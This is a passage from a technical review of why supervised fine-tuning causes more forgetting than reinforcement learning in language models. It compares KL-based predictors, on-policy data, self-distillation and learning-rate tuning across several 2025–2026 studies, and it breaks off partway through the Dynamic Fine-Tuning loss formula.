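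For tasks that take several steps, the examples should show correct reasoning as well as the answer. Several different solutions to each problem work better than one, and training repeatedly on a small set does not fully make up for a lack of variety. The strongest available model is not always the best source of solutions. For both models that Hou and colleagues trained, solutions from the model's own RL-trained version worked better than solutions from Qwen3-14B, and mixing in a small or moderate share from Qwen3-14B sometimes helped slightly more. The best share was 10% for one model and 50% for the other, so a developer would have to find it by trial.

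Hard examples need the most judgement. Sampling eight answers to each example from the model before training shows which ones it fails all eight times. Some of those will have wrong or ambiguous labels and can be removed. The rest may be the reason for training the model. For these, a solution written in steps the model is already fairly likely to produce should do less damage than a bare answer it would almost never give, though none of these experiments tested that directly.

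## Why training on a model's own outputs changes it less

Varied prompts and better demonstrations can repair SFT, but that doesn't explain why RL works without them. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. Most tasks have many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to what the model already does, a tendency they call RL's Razor. SFT instead trains the model to match the demonstrations, even if they are far from what it already does. Other experiments also show that RL usually changes a model less, but it is less clear that this explains the difference in forgetting.

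### Predicting forgetting from distance

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator. For SFT in mathematics and chemistry, they collected correct solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. For RL on the language tasks, they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They left out the penalty usually added to keep the model close to its starting point. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

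As accuracy on the new task rose, accuracy on earlier tasks barely changed along RL's frontier but fell along SFT's. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a large loss on earlier ones. In chemistry and tool use, most of the loss came as SFT approached its highest accuracy on the new task. Starting from a 7B or 14B model didn't improve SFT's trade-off in chemistry. However, Joshi and colleagues found that SFT causes far less forgetting when developers tune it for retention.

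Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method. The best predictor was KL(base‖trained), averaged over prompts from the new task, which a developer can compute during training without data from earlier tasks. A quadratic fit to this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting between runs in the language models (R² = 0.71), and 96% in a toy task with many more runs. Other candidates did worse in the toy task, including the size of the change in the weights (R² of 0.34 to 0.58) and in the network's internal activations (0.52 to 0.55).

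One rival explanation was that RL changes only a few parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern to bfloat16, a number format that stores so few digits that rounding can erase a very small update. When they repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the model performed the same, but the changes were no longer limited to a few parameters.

### A task with many right answers

The toy task, ParityMNIST, uses pictures of handwritten digits. Any digit of the same parity counts as correct, so for a picture of a 4, the network can answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a small network on 500 of these pictures and 500 pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

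RL rewards any digit with the correct parity, while SFT trains on specific labels. One version of SFT labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another labeled even digits 0 or 4 and odd digits 1 or 5. Both caused more forgetting than RL. The two SFT versions had different trade-offs between the two tasks, but forgetting followed the same curve when plotted against KL divergence.

Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would change the network least. For each picture, they took the network's original probabilities, removed the incorrect digits, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and drew labels from the result. SFT on these "oracle" labels preserved more of the earlier ability than RL did. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network roughly matched RL. In this task, then, the labels used in SFT caused the forgetting, not its loss function.

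### The nearest correct policy

Suppose a base model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.6. Removing the wrong answer and rescaling gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). This multiplies both remaining probabilities by 2.5, so KL(trained‖base) is ln 2.5, or about 0.92 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the smallest divergence possible for an always-correct policy. A model that copies only the rarer correct answer has the policy (0, 1, 0). It is also always right, but it is much further from the base, with a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

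Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a 0/1 reward finds this nearest policy under certain conditions. Their proof treats RL as a repeated cycle in which the model samples answers, keeps the correct ones, and refits itself to them. Because the model generates the answers, they initially appear in the proportions it already gives them. The proof assumes that the possible policies form a mathematically convenient family, which those of neural networks generally don't, and that each refit is almost exact.

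Ordinary training takes small steps, which give a different result even with three answers. If training adjusts a separate score for each answer, the expected update raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so the score of the more common correct answer rises faster. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the policy gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. Its KL(trained‖base) is 1.02, compared with 0.86 for the nearest policy with the same error rate. RL therefore stays fairly close to the base model, but the second correct answer loses much of its probability.

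The theorem also concerns KL(trained‖base), whereas KL(base‖trained) predicts forgetting. The second divergence is infinite if the trained model gives zero probability to any answer the base model sometimes gives, even a wrong one, so it is infinite for any policy that never makes the base model's mistakes. If the trained model keeps a little probability on every answer, both divergences are finite, but they can rank two models differently.

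| Trained model | KL(trained‖base) | KL(base‖trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the correct answers at 3 to 1, wrong answer at 0.01% | 0.92 | 4.85 |
| Gives the rarer correct answer 98% of the time, the others 1% each | 2.16 | 3.25 |

The first model has kept its old preferences and is almost never wrong, but it has moved further as measured by the forgetting predictor. The theorem therefore doesn't show that RL minimizes the predictor. In ParityMNIST, the direction of the KL divergence made little difference, since KL(trained‖base) also predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.93.

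### On-policy data or negative examples?

RL might cause less forgetting because it trains the model on its own answers, or because it also trains the model on wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these explanations by training on the chemistry task with four methods.

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
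| Answers from other sources | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the current model and trains on the correct ones, so it is SFT with constantly refreshed data. SimPO trains the model to prefer a demonstration over a wrong answer from another model. 1–0 Reinforce retained earlier abilities about as well as GRPO, while SimPO retained them only about as well as SFT. At least on this one task, on-policy data seems to protect earlier abilities, rather than learning from wrong answers.

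Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) came to the same view in *Retaining by Doing*, using other tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8B parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown number game, then tested them on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct generated the SFT answers. Each cell gives the gain on the trained task, then the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

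| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

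REINFORCE is an older RL algorithm that doesn't compare each rollout with others for the same prompt. Models trained with it learned less than those trained with GRPO in most cases but forgot almost as little, so GRPO's way of computing advantages doesn't explain the low forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO also made little difference, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT also made ordinary conversation worse. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, Llama 8B won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before training. After training on Countdown, it won 42.0% with RL and none with SFT.

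### Mode-seeking and mode-covering

Theory seems at first to predict that RL, rather than SFT, would make a model lose its old behavior. Measured against the training target, SFT minimizes the forward KL, and RL with a drift penalty minimizes the reverse KL. Theorists call forward KL mode-covering because a model that minimizes it spreads out to cover every mode, or peak, of the target distribution. They call reverse KL mode-seeking because a model can score well on it by covering one peak and leaving out the others.

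Chen and colleagues tested the reasoning in a simulation with bell curves. The target had an old peak, for what the model already knew, and a new one for the task. When the model had a single peak, which started over the old one, it forgot slightly less with forward KL than with reverse KL, in line with the usual intuition. Once both methods had learned the new task equally well, the model's overlap with the old peak had dropped by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL.

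When the model itself had two peaks, the result reversed. Reverse KL moved the model's spare peak to the new target and left the old one almost unchanged. Forward KL, with samples from the new task alone, stretched the spare peak towards the target but also drew probability from the old peak, whose overlap dropped by 0.12. A lower learning rate avoided this damage, but the model then failed to learn the new peak. RL's advantage was also limited, because reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new peak was further from where the model started.

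Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics of the two-peak case. Let β be the share of probability that the model gives to the old peak. If the peaks do not overlap, the forward KL on new data is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_\beta)=\log\frac{1}{1-\beta}+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\|\,q_{\text{new}}),$$

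where p_new is the distribution of new data and q_new is the model's new peak. The first term is 1.39 when β is 0.75 and falls steadily to zero as β does. SFT on new data alone therefore lowers its loss by giving up the old peak, even if the model already has both peaks exactly right. With reverse KL, the best value of β equals the old peak's share in the target.

But in this theorem, the reverse KL's target includes old behavior, while the forward KL's target has only new data. If both targets had only new data, both objectives would reach their minimum at β = 0, since either divergence is zero only when the model matches its target exactly. In real RL, old behavior enters the target through the KL penalty, yet in the experiments RL mostly retained earlier abilities without that penalty. The theorem therefore explains SFT's losses better than RL's retention.

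A mixture of peaks also represents forgetting between tasks only roughly. A language model has a separate distribution over answers for every prompt, so making an answer to a chemistry question more likely doesn't directly make any answer to a programming question less likely. Training on chemistry questions affects the programming answers because both depend on the same parameters, and the mixture leaves out this sharing.

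### How fresh the data must be

Sampling new answers at every step takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested how often the data need refreshing. With Self-SFT, they sampled five answers per prompt from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (full passes through the data). With Iterative-SFT, they sampled again at the start of each epoch.

Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. Training Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU this way lowered its scores on other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. In tests of 1.5B and 7B Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, Iterative-SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run also did well, with slightly less learning and slightly more forgetting than GRPO.

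The failure of Self-SFT is hard to reconcile with RL's Razor. Correct answers sampled from the initial model follow the same distribution as the oracle labels in ParityMNIST, so training on them should lead to the nearest correct policy. But Self-SFT on MMLU moved Llama-3.2-1B by 39.3, as measured by KL(base‖trained), while GRPO moved it by 4.1. In Self-SFT, the model probably learned the particular answers in a small, fixed sample instead of the distribution they came from. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced forgetting but also reduced the gain, even after ten epochs. So how much a model changes depends on how it learns from the data as well as how close the data are to its initial outputs.

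For a developer who can check answers automatically, Iterative-SFT is a compromise that requires fairly few resources. It needs a round of sampling before each epoch, but not a full RL system.

### When distance does not predict forgetting

Chen and colleagues also tested the KL law directly on their two smallest models. Each cell gives KL(base‖trained) on the new task, followed by the drop on other tasks, in points.

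| Model and method | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 52.4 / 6.9 | 39.3 / 34.6 | 796.7 / 25.3 |
| Llama 1B, SFT | 61.1 / 26.2 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 1254.7 / 24.2 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 2.6 / 1.6 | 4.1 / 0.3 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 25.0 / 3.0 | 3.0 / 14.0 | 896.1 / 19.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SFT | 47.8 / 6.2 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 846.6 / 29.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 1.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

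GRPO always moved the model least, as measured by KL, and forgot least. But in four of the six comparisons between Self-SFT and SFT, the method that moved the model further forgot less. KL predicted forgetting even less well across tasks. With Self-SFT on MMLU, Qwen moved by 3.0 and lost 14 points, but with GRPO on Countdown it moved by 34.9 and lost less than one point. Over all the runs, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. Each KL value is an estimate from 100 examples, and values may not be comparable between tasks, so this is a harder test of whether KL predicts forgetting than the one in ParityMNIST. A developer setting one KL limit for every task would face the same difficulty.

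A small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) measured distance differently, by comparing samples of the models' rollouts. SFT and on-policy distillation (training a student on its own rollouts to match a teacher's token probabilities) moved the model almost equally far, by 0.01093 and 0.01092, but the model kept 83% of its earlier performance after SFT and 95% after distillation.

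One problem is that Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove a bound for the change in average reward on an old task:

$$|\Delta R_{\text{old}}|\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,D_{\text{old}}}$$

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D_old is the average KL(old‖new) per token on old prompts, along answers written by the old model. If the model barely changes on old prompts, it cannot forget much, however far it moves on the new task. The bound is too loose to predict actual losses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, it guarantees a loss of at most 5 points only if D_old is below 0.000025 nats. But it does show that the change on old prompts is what matters for forgetting, and prompts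 from the new task can substitute for them only if the two tasks are similar.

GRPO's usual penalty also measures drift on the new task. Luo and colleagues tested this penalty on a sequence of image-reasoning tasks where RL itself caused forgetting. It consistently reduced learning and did not reliably improve final accuracy. In one of their three models, it raised average accuracy at the end of the sequence from 48.5% to 52.2%.

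Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, used SFT to train four chat models on news-style and biomedical documents. The models lost about as much in instruction following, mathematics and programming with a KL penalty as without one. Abilities that had improved most during the original post-training fell most, with a correlation of about 0.9, while abilities that dated from pretraining hardly changed. A single distance measured on the new task doesn't show which abilities will suffer.

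KL on the new task is still a useful warning sign when a developer compares runs on the same task. But a low value doesn't show that the model has kept its earlier abilities, so the developer has to test them.

### Correct answers in another style

*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows one way that imitating correct demonstrations can make a model wrong about something else, using a simple model that gives one-token answers. Each answer has a meaning and a style. For example, "4" and "four" mean the same thing, but a teacher may always write "four". RL rewards both equally, while SFT also teaches the teacher's preference.

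The model scores every possible answer and gives the one with the highest score. Suppose it can express "yes" in two ways and "no" in two ways, and the right answer to a question from an old task is "no". Both ways of saying "no" score 1.0, and both ways of saying "yes" score 0.6, so the model is right. It then trains on a new task whose teacher strongly prefers one way of saying "yes". On the old question, this raises the preferred wording to 1.3 and lowers the other to −0.1. The average score for "yes" is still 0.6, but the preferred wording now beats "no", and the model gives the wrong answer. (The numbers are invented; the decomposition into meaning and style comes from Liang and colleagues.)

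The preference carries over to the old question because the scores depend on features of the prompt. If prompts in the new task share a feature, SFT ties the preferred style to that feature, which also favors the style on old prompts that have it. For a given model and prompt, SFT and RL move the average scores for each meaning in the same direction, though RL moves them less. But unlike SFT, RL with exact updates never creates a preference between styles if the model starts without one.

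Liang and colleagues prove that SFT must then make some errors on a previously perfect task, while RL makes none. The proof assumes that the new prompts have a nonzero average and that the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other. Both tasks return to perfect accuracy if SFT continues long enough with small steps. In simulations of eight tasks in a row, with updates averaged over thousands of prompts, SFT forgot at every learning rate and RL did not forget. With only 25 prompts per task, RL forgot too, though less than SFT.

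Real language models have style preferences before training starts, and RL can strengthen them. RL in this model follows the same update rule as in the three-answer example, where the more common correct answer gained more probability than the less common one. The strengthened preference was at least already present in the language model, which fits the idea that RL keeps a model close to where it started.

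If this account is right, demonstrations in the model's own wording should do less damage. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried something similar by fine-tuning each model on its own rephrasings of the documents, but the models forgot roughly as much as before. This suggests that style is not the only cause of forgetting, though it could still be a cause in other kinds of SFT, since these models were learning new facts.

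### What changes inside the model

Shenfeld and colleagues also examined how training changed the models' internal representations. They measured which random Wikipedia paragraphs each model represents as similar, and compared the pattern with the base model's. On a scale where 1 means no change, the RL-trained model scored 0.94 and the SFT-trained model 0.56, though both had reached similar accuracy on the new task.

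Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, studied individual features, which are patterns of activation that recur across many texts. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on 47,000 mathematics problems, either with GRPO or with SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. They compared the resulting models using a sparse crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. The crosscoder shows how strongly each feature contributes to each model.

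Most features contributed about equally to the base and trained models, but SFT added many that were nearly unique to the trained model and nearly eliminated others that the base model had used. RL did little of either. A check with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern. However, the SFT runs used a learning rate fifty times higher than the RL runs (5 × 10⁻⁵ against 1 × 10⁻⁶), which may explain some of the difference.

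Shi and colleagues also report that SFT's distinctive features appeared early and stayed, while RL's kept changing until late in training. This evidence is weaker because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn that features from separate crosscoders don't necessarily correspond. RL's features also differed so little from the base model's that small fluctuations could easily change which ones ranked highest.

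Their most ambitious claim is that a few features cause RL's transfer from mathematics to other subjects. They took questions outside mathematics that the base model got wrong and the RL-trained model got right, and looked for features that were more active in the RL-trained model on all five tests. They found 50 such features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Switching these features off in the RL-trained models made 14% to 46% of the correct answers wrong. Setting them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

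These numbers are less impressive than they look because of how Shi and colleagues chose the questions. The RL-trained model had answered all of them correctly and the base model had answered all of them wrongly, so any disturbance could only lower the RL-trained model's score or raise the base model's. With four options per question, random guessing would correct about 25% of the base model's errors. Six of the ten improvements were larger than that, so the features probably have some effect, but Shi and colleagues report no control in which they altered the same number of randomly chosen features.

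It is also unclear what the features do. Before training, the 4B model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 23.6% on OpenBookQA, which has four, so it did about as well as guessing. On these tests, the features may only help the model answer multiple-choice questions in the expected way.

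## Tuning SFT for both gain and retention

Reports of severe forgetting after SFT often come from runs that used one fixed recipe, or settings that researchers chose only to raise the score on the new task. Joshi and colleagues reran several of these comparisons with different learning rates, which scale how far each update moves the model's weights, and different batch sizes, the number of examples behind each update. When both were lower, models usually learned about as much from SFT as before and forgot far less.

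### Similar gains, different losses

The clearest pair of runs is on the ToolUse task, where Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT at two settings. They also used self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the demonstration. The last three columns show results on three of the six tests of earlier abilities.

| Training on ToolUse | ToolUse | Six earlier abilities | Following instructions | Programming | General knowledge |
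|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| SFT, learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 |
| SFT, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| Self-distillation, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, batch size 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 |

The gentler SFT run gained 1.03 points less on ToolUse, a difference of one answer, and kept 9.27 points more on the earlier abilities.

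Joshi and colleagues also revisited the experiments in which Chen and colleagues found that SFT forgets far more than GRPO. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average drop on five other tasks.

| Model and new task | SFT, settings from the released code | SFT, lower learning rate and batch size | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
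| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Retuning SFT removes most of the difference in forgetting between SFT and GRPO with the 8B model. The retuned SFT runs are still off-policy, so on-policy data can't be the only way to learn a task without much forgetting. With the 1B model, GRPO still forgets less. The comparison slightly favours SFT, because Joshi and colleagues searched for better SFT settings but ran GRPO with only one configuration per task. They also left out Countdown, where SFT had caused a lot of forgetting, because the published demonstrations for it contain no reasoning.

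### Three tasks and 21 settings

Joshi and colleagues tuned both SFT and self-distillation on three tasks to compare the two methods more fairly. Science has 2,674 four-option training questions, and ToolUse has 4,046 training requests. The third task uses 1,501 questions from the American bar exam, with explanations for the model to imitate.

They tried seven learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, which gave 21 combinations per task for SFT. Self-distillation has one more hyperparameter to tune, so it had 42. They trained each combination for two epochs with three random seeds, and after each run they tested the model on nine earlier abilities.

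The table shows the runs they would have chosen by the joint score and by gain alone, again as gain and drop.

| Task and method | Chosen by joint score | Chosen by gain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Science, SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 36.8 / 8.5 |
| Science, self-distillation | 37.0 / 3.2 | 38.3 / 6.4 |
| ToolUse, SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.8 |
| ToolUse, self-distillation | 28.5 / 2.1 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam, SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 9.9 |
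| Bar exam, self-distillation | 26.7 / 5.4 | 26.8 / 8.5 |

On Science and ToolUse, the joint scores of SFT and self-distillation differ by less than a point. On the bar exam, self-distillation gains more and forgets about half as much. If the developer accepts a drop of at most 3 points from forgetting, SFT can gain only 7.3 points on the bar exam, compared with 18.5 for self-distillation. Under the same limit, the methods are nearly equal on the other two tasks.

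Self-distillation also tolerates a wider range of learning rates than SFT before forgetting becomes severe, though choosing its settings by gain alone still lowers retention by several points. It uses about 1.9 times as much training compute as SFT.

The next table breaks down the runs chosen by joint score into the nine abilities. The first four tests have fixed answer options, and in the other five the model must write an answer. (Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.)

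| Test | Base model | Science, SFT | Science, self-distillation | Bar exam, SFT | Bar exam, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 71.7 |
| Commonsense (HellaSwag) | 62.0 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 71.0 | 72.7 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 72.6 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 47.9 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 39.3 | 45.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 73.3 | 64.2 | 57.7 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
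| Programming (MBPP and HumanEval) | 60.1 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 72.3 | 70.2 | 70.2 | 52.9 | 70.0 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.4 | 10.7 | 11.8 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildGuardTest) | 77.2 | 75.1 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.9 |

After SFT on the bar exam, the model lost an average of 16 points on tasks with written answers and 2.4 points on tasks with fixed options. At the highest learning rate, it lost 20 to 49 points on written answers and 3 to 8 on fixed options, depending on the task and method.

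SFT's small average loss on Science combines larger changes in both directions. Instruction following fell by 9 points, while programming rose by nearly 6. The drop in instruction following would probably not seem mild to a developer whose product depends on exact formatting.

The problem also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. SFT again did about as well as self-distillation on Science and ToolUse but worse on the bar exam, where training lowered the model's mathematics score from 76.2 to 56.6. The bar-exam gains are hard to interpret because many test questions reword training questions, so the score partly measures recall.

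### Finding a good setting cheaply

Testing nine abilities after each of 21 runs is expensive. Joshi and colleagues suggest a search that needs far fewer runs:

1. Start with the smallest batch size and the middle learning rate on the list.
2. If the earlier abilities fall by more than 2 points on average, go to the middle of the remaining lower rates. Otherwise, go to the middle of the remaining higher ones. Repeat until no rates remain.
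3. Take the run with the best joint score and try the next larger batch size at the same learning rate.
4. If the joint score improves, repeat the search at that batch size. If it doesn't, stop.

With seven learning rates, the second step ends after three runs. The larger batch never helped on these tasks, so the whole search took four runs instead of 21. When Joshi and colleagues applied the search to their finished results, it found the best SFT setting for Science and ToolUse. On the bar exam, the setting it found had a joint score 2.72 points below the best, probably because the best setting lowered retention by 9.9 points and the search turns back at a drop of 2 points.

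Developers can also test only a few earlier abilities, because most of them rose and fell together across settings. Joshi and colleagues tried all 84 groups of three abilities on Science, and 23 of them led to the same choice as the full set for both methods. From these they picked general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Those three also led to the same choices as the full set on ToolUse and the bar exam, and they need about 1,300 validation questions instead of 3,300. Picking another of the 23 groups would have made little difference, since none would have lowered the joint score on the other two tasks by more than 1.4 points.

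Spotting a bad run from the training itself, without testing earlier abilities, would take even less work. Joshi and colleagues tracked the loss on the new task and several measures of how far the weights had moved, but neither separated the runs that forgot severely from the rest. They didn't report trying KL(base‖trained), which Shenfeld and colleagues had found useful for comparing runs on one task.

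Changing the length of training did not make up for a poorly chosen learning rate. Severe forgetting began early, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. On Science, a third epoch at a low rate helped a little but still gained less than two epochs at a higher rate.

### Why the learning rate matters

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already found that the learning rate had a large effect on retention. They trained three models of 3B to 4B parameters to do medical calculations from patient notes. At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, the models averaged 53.4% on the calculations and 69.2% on general tests of instruction following, mathematics and programming. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the calculation average was 2.4 points higher, at 55.8%, but the general average was 31 points lower, at 38.1%.

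The learning rate that did so much damage here is the lowest on Joshi and colleagues' list. A rate that is safe for one model and dataset can therefore do serious harm with another, so searching for a rate is better than copying one from a paper. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that the severity of forgetting, and which abilities suffered, depended on both the model and the new task.

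Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound that shows how the size of the steps can matter. Suppose training must lower the loss on the new data by Δ. Under their assumptions, the loss on old data rises by at most

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\;\le\;k_1\,\Delta+k_2\,\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where λ is the size of each step and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term. They leave the first term alone, so the theorem doesn't promise that a low enough learning rate will prevent forgetting altogether.

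A second theorem concerns hard tokens, which are tokens the model gives a low probability. For a fixed limit on forgetting, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of hard tokens in an example, so four times as many hard tokens would halve the safe step. This fits another of their experiments, in which models learned to judge whether a product matches a shopping query. When the examples contained only the label, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ did about as well as 1 × 10⁻⁶, but when they also contained reasoning, the lower rate was better. Including written reasoning helps models generalize to changed tasks, but it may require a lower learning rate.

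Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether low learning rates reduce forgetting only because the model learns less. They trained four models of about 1B parameters on conversations and tested six general abilities. All runs lost some ability, but among runs with the same training loss, those with higher learning rates lost more, so slower learning is not the only reason low rates reduce forgetting. The internal features of the models trained at higher rates had also turned further from the base model's, as measured by the angle between the main directions in which each model's activations vary.

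Rofin and colleagues traced this difference to single steps. As they lengthened a step, the features turned in proportion, but the loss fell less than proportionally because long steps overshoot. Suppose, as an invented example, that a step of size α turns the features by α and lowers the loss by α − α²/2. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5, so a run with the long steps turns the features 1.8 times as far to achieve the same reduction in loss.

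This may also explain why Joshi and colleagues saw no sign of the problem in the training loss, since two runs can have the same loss and very different features.

### Why longer pretraining can make forgetting worse

In 2025, Springer and colleagues reported that a model pretrained for longer can perform better before fine-tuning but worse after it, which they called catastrophic overtraining. Rofin and colleagues suggest that this has more to do with the learning rate at the end of pretraining than with the amount of text. If seeing more text were the direct cause, developers would have to reconsider how much they use in pretraining.

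Their account depends on sharpness, which is how strongly the loss curves around the model's current weights. In a sharp model, a small change to the weights has a large effect. Greater sharpness increases the overshoot, so in the example above it would enlarge the α² term, as a longer step does. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive pretraining checkpoints at the same learning rate, the later, sharper ones behaved as if the rate had been higher.

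The learning rate η limits sharpness during pretraining, because gradient descent becomes unstable where the curvature exceeds about 2/η. Developers usually lower η towards the end, which raises this limit and lets the model settle in sharper regions. Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of checkpoints by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B were useful cases because their developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sharpness stayed flat until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

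The timing is good evidence that the learning rate is the cause rather than the amount of text, but it is only a correlation, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Most of their experiments used models of 1B to 3B parameters. They also compared training losses, not scores on new examples, so their results don't show how much gain is lost by fine-tuning at a low rate. Developers who pretrain their own models could lower the learning rate less, or later, during pretraining. Everyone else starts from a finished model, which is probably at its sharpest, and can only take smaller steps in fine-tuning.

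### SFT as a policy gradient

If hard tokens cause much of the damage, another remedy is to give them less weight in the loss. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrive at such a method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), by rewriting SFT as a kind of RL. For a prompt x with the demonstration y*, the gradient of the SFT loss is −∇log π(y*|x). The same quantity can be written as an average over answers sampled from the model:

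$$-\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)\;=\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

We can check this by writing the average as a sum over answers, each weighted by its probability π(y|x). The indicator 𝟏[y = y*] is 1 for the demonstration and 0 for every other answer, so only the demonstration's term remains, and its probability cancels the π in the denominator. The right-hand side is a policy gradient, the kind of update that RL uses. Its reward is 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise, divided by the answer's probability. A demonstration with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with probability 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000.

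DFT removes this weight by multiplying by the probability again. Wu and colleagues do this separately for each token, because the probability of a whole answer is too small to be useful. When they tried it on whole answers, the model learned almost nothing. With p_t for the probability of the t-th token, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t\Big],$$

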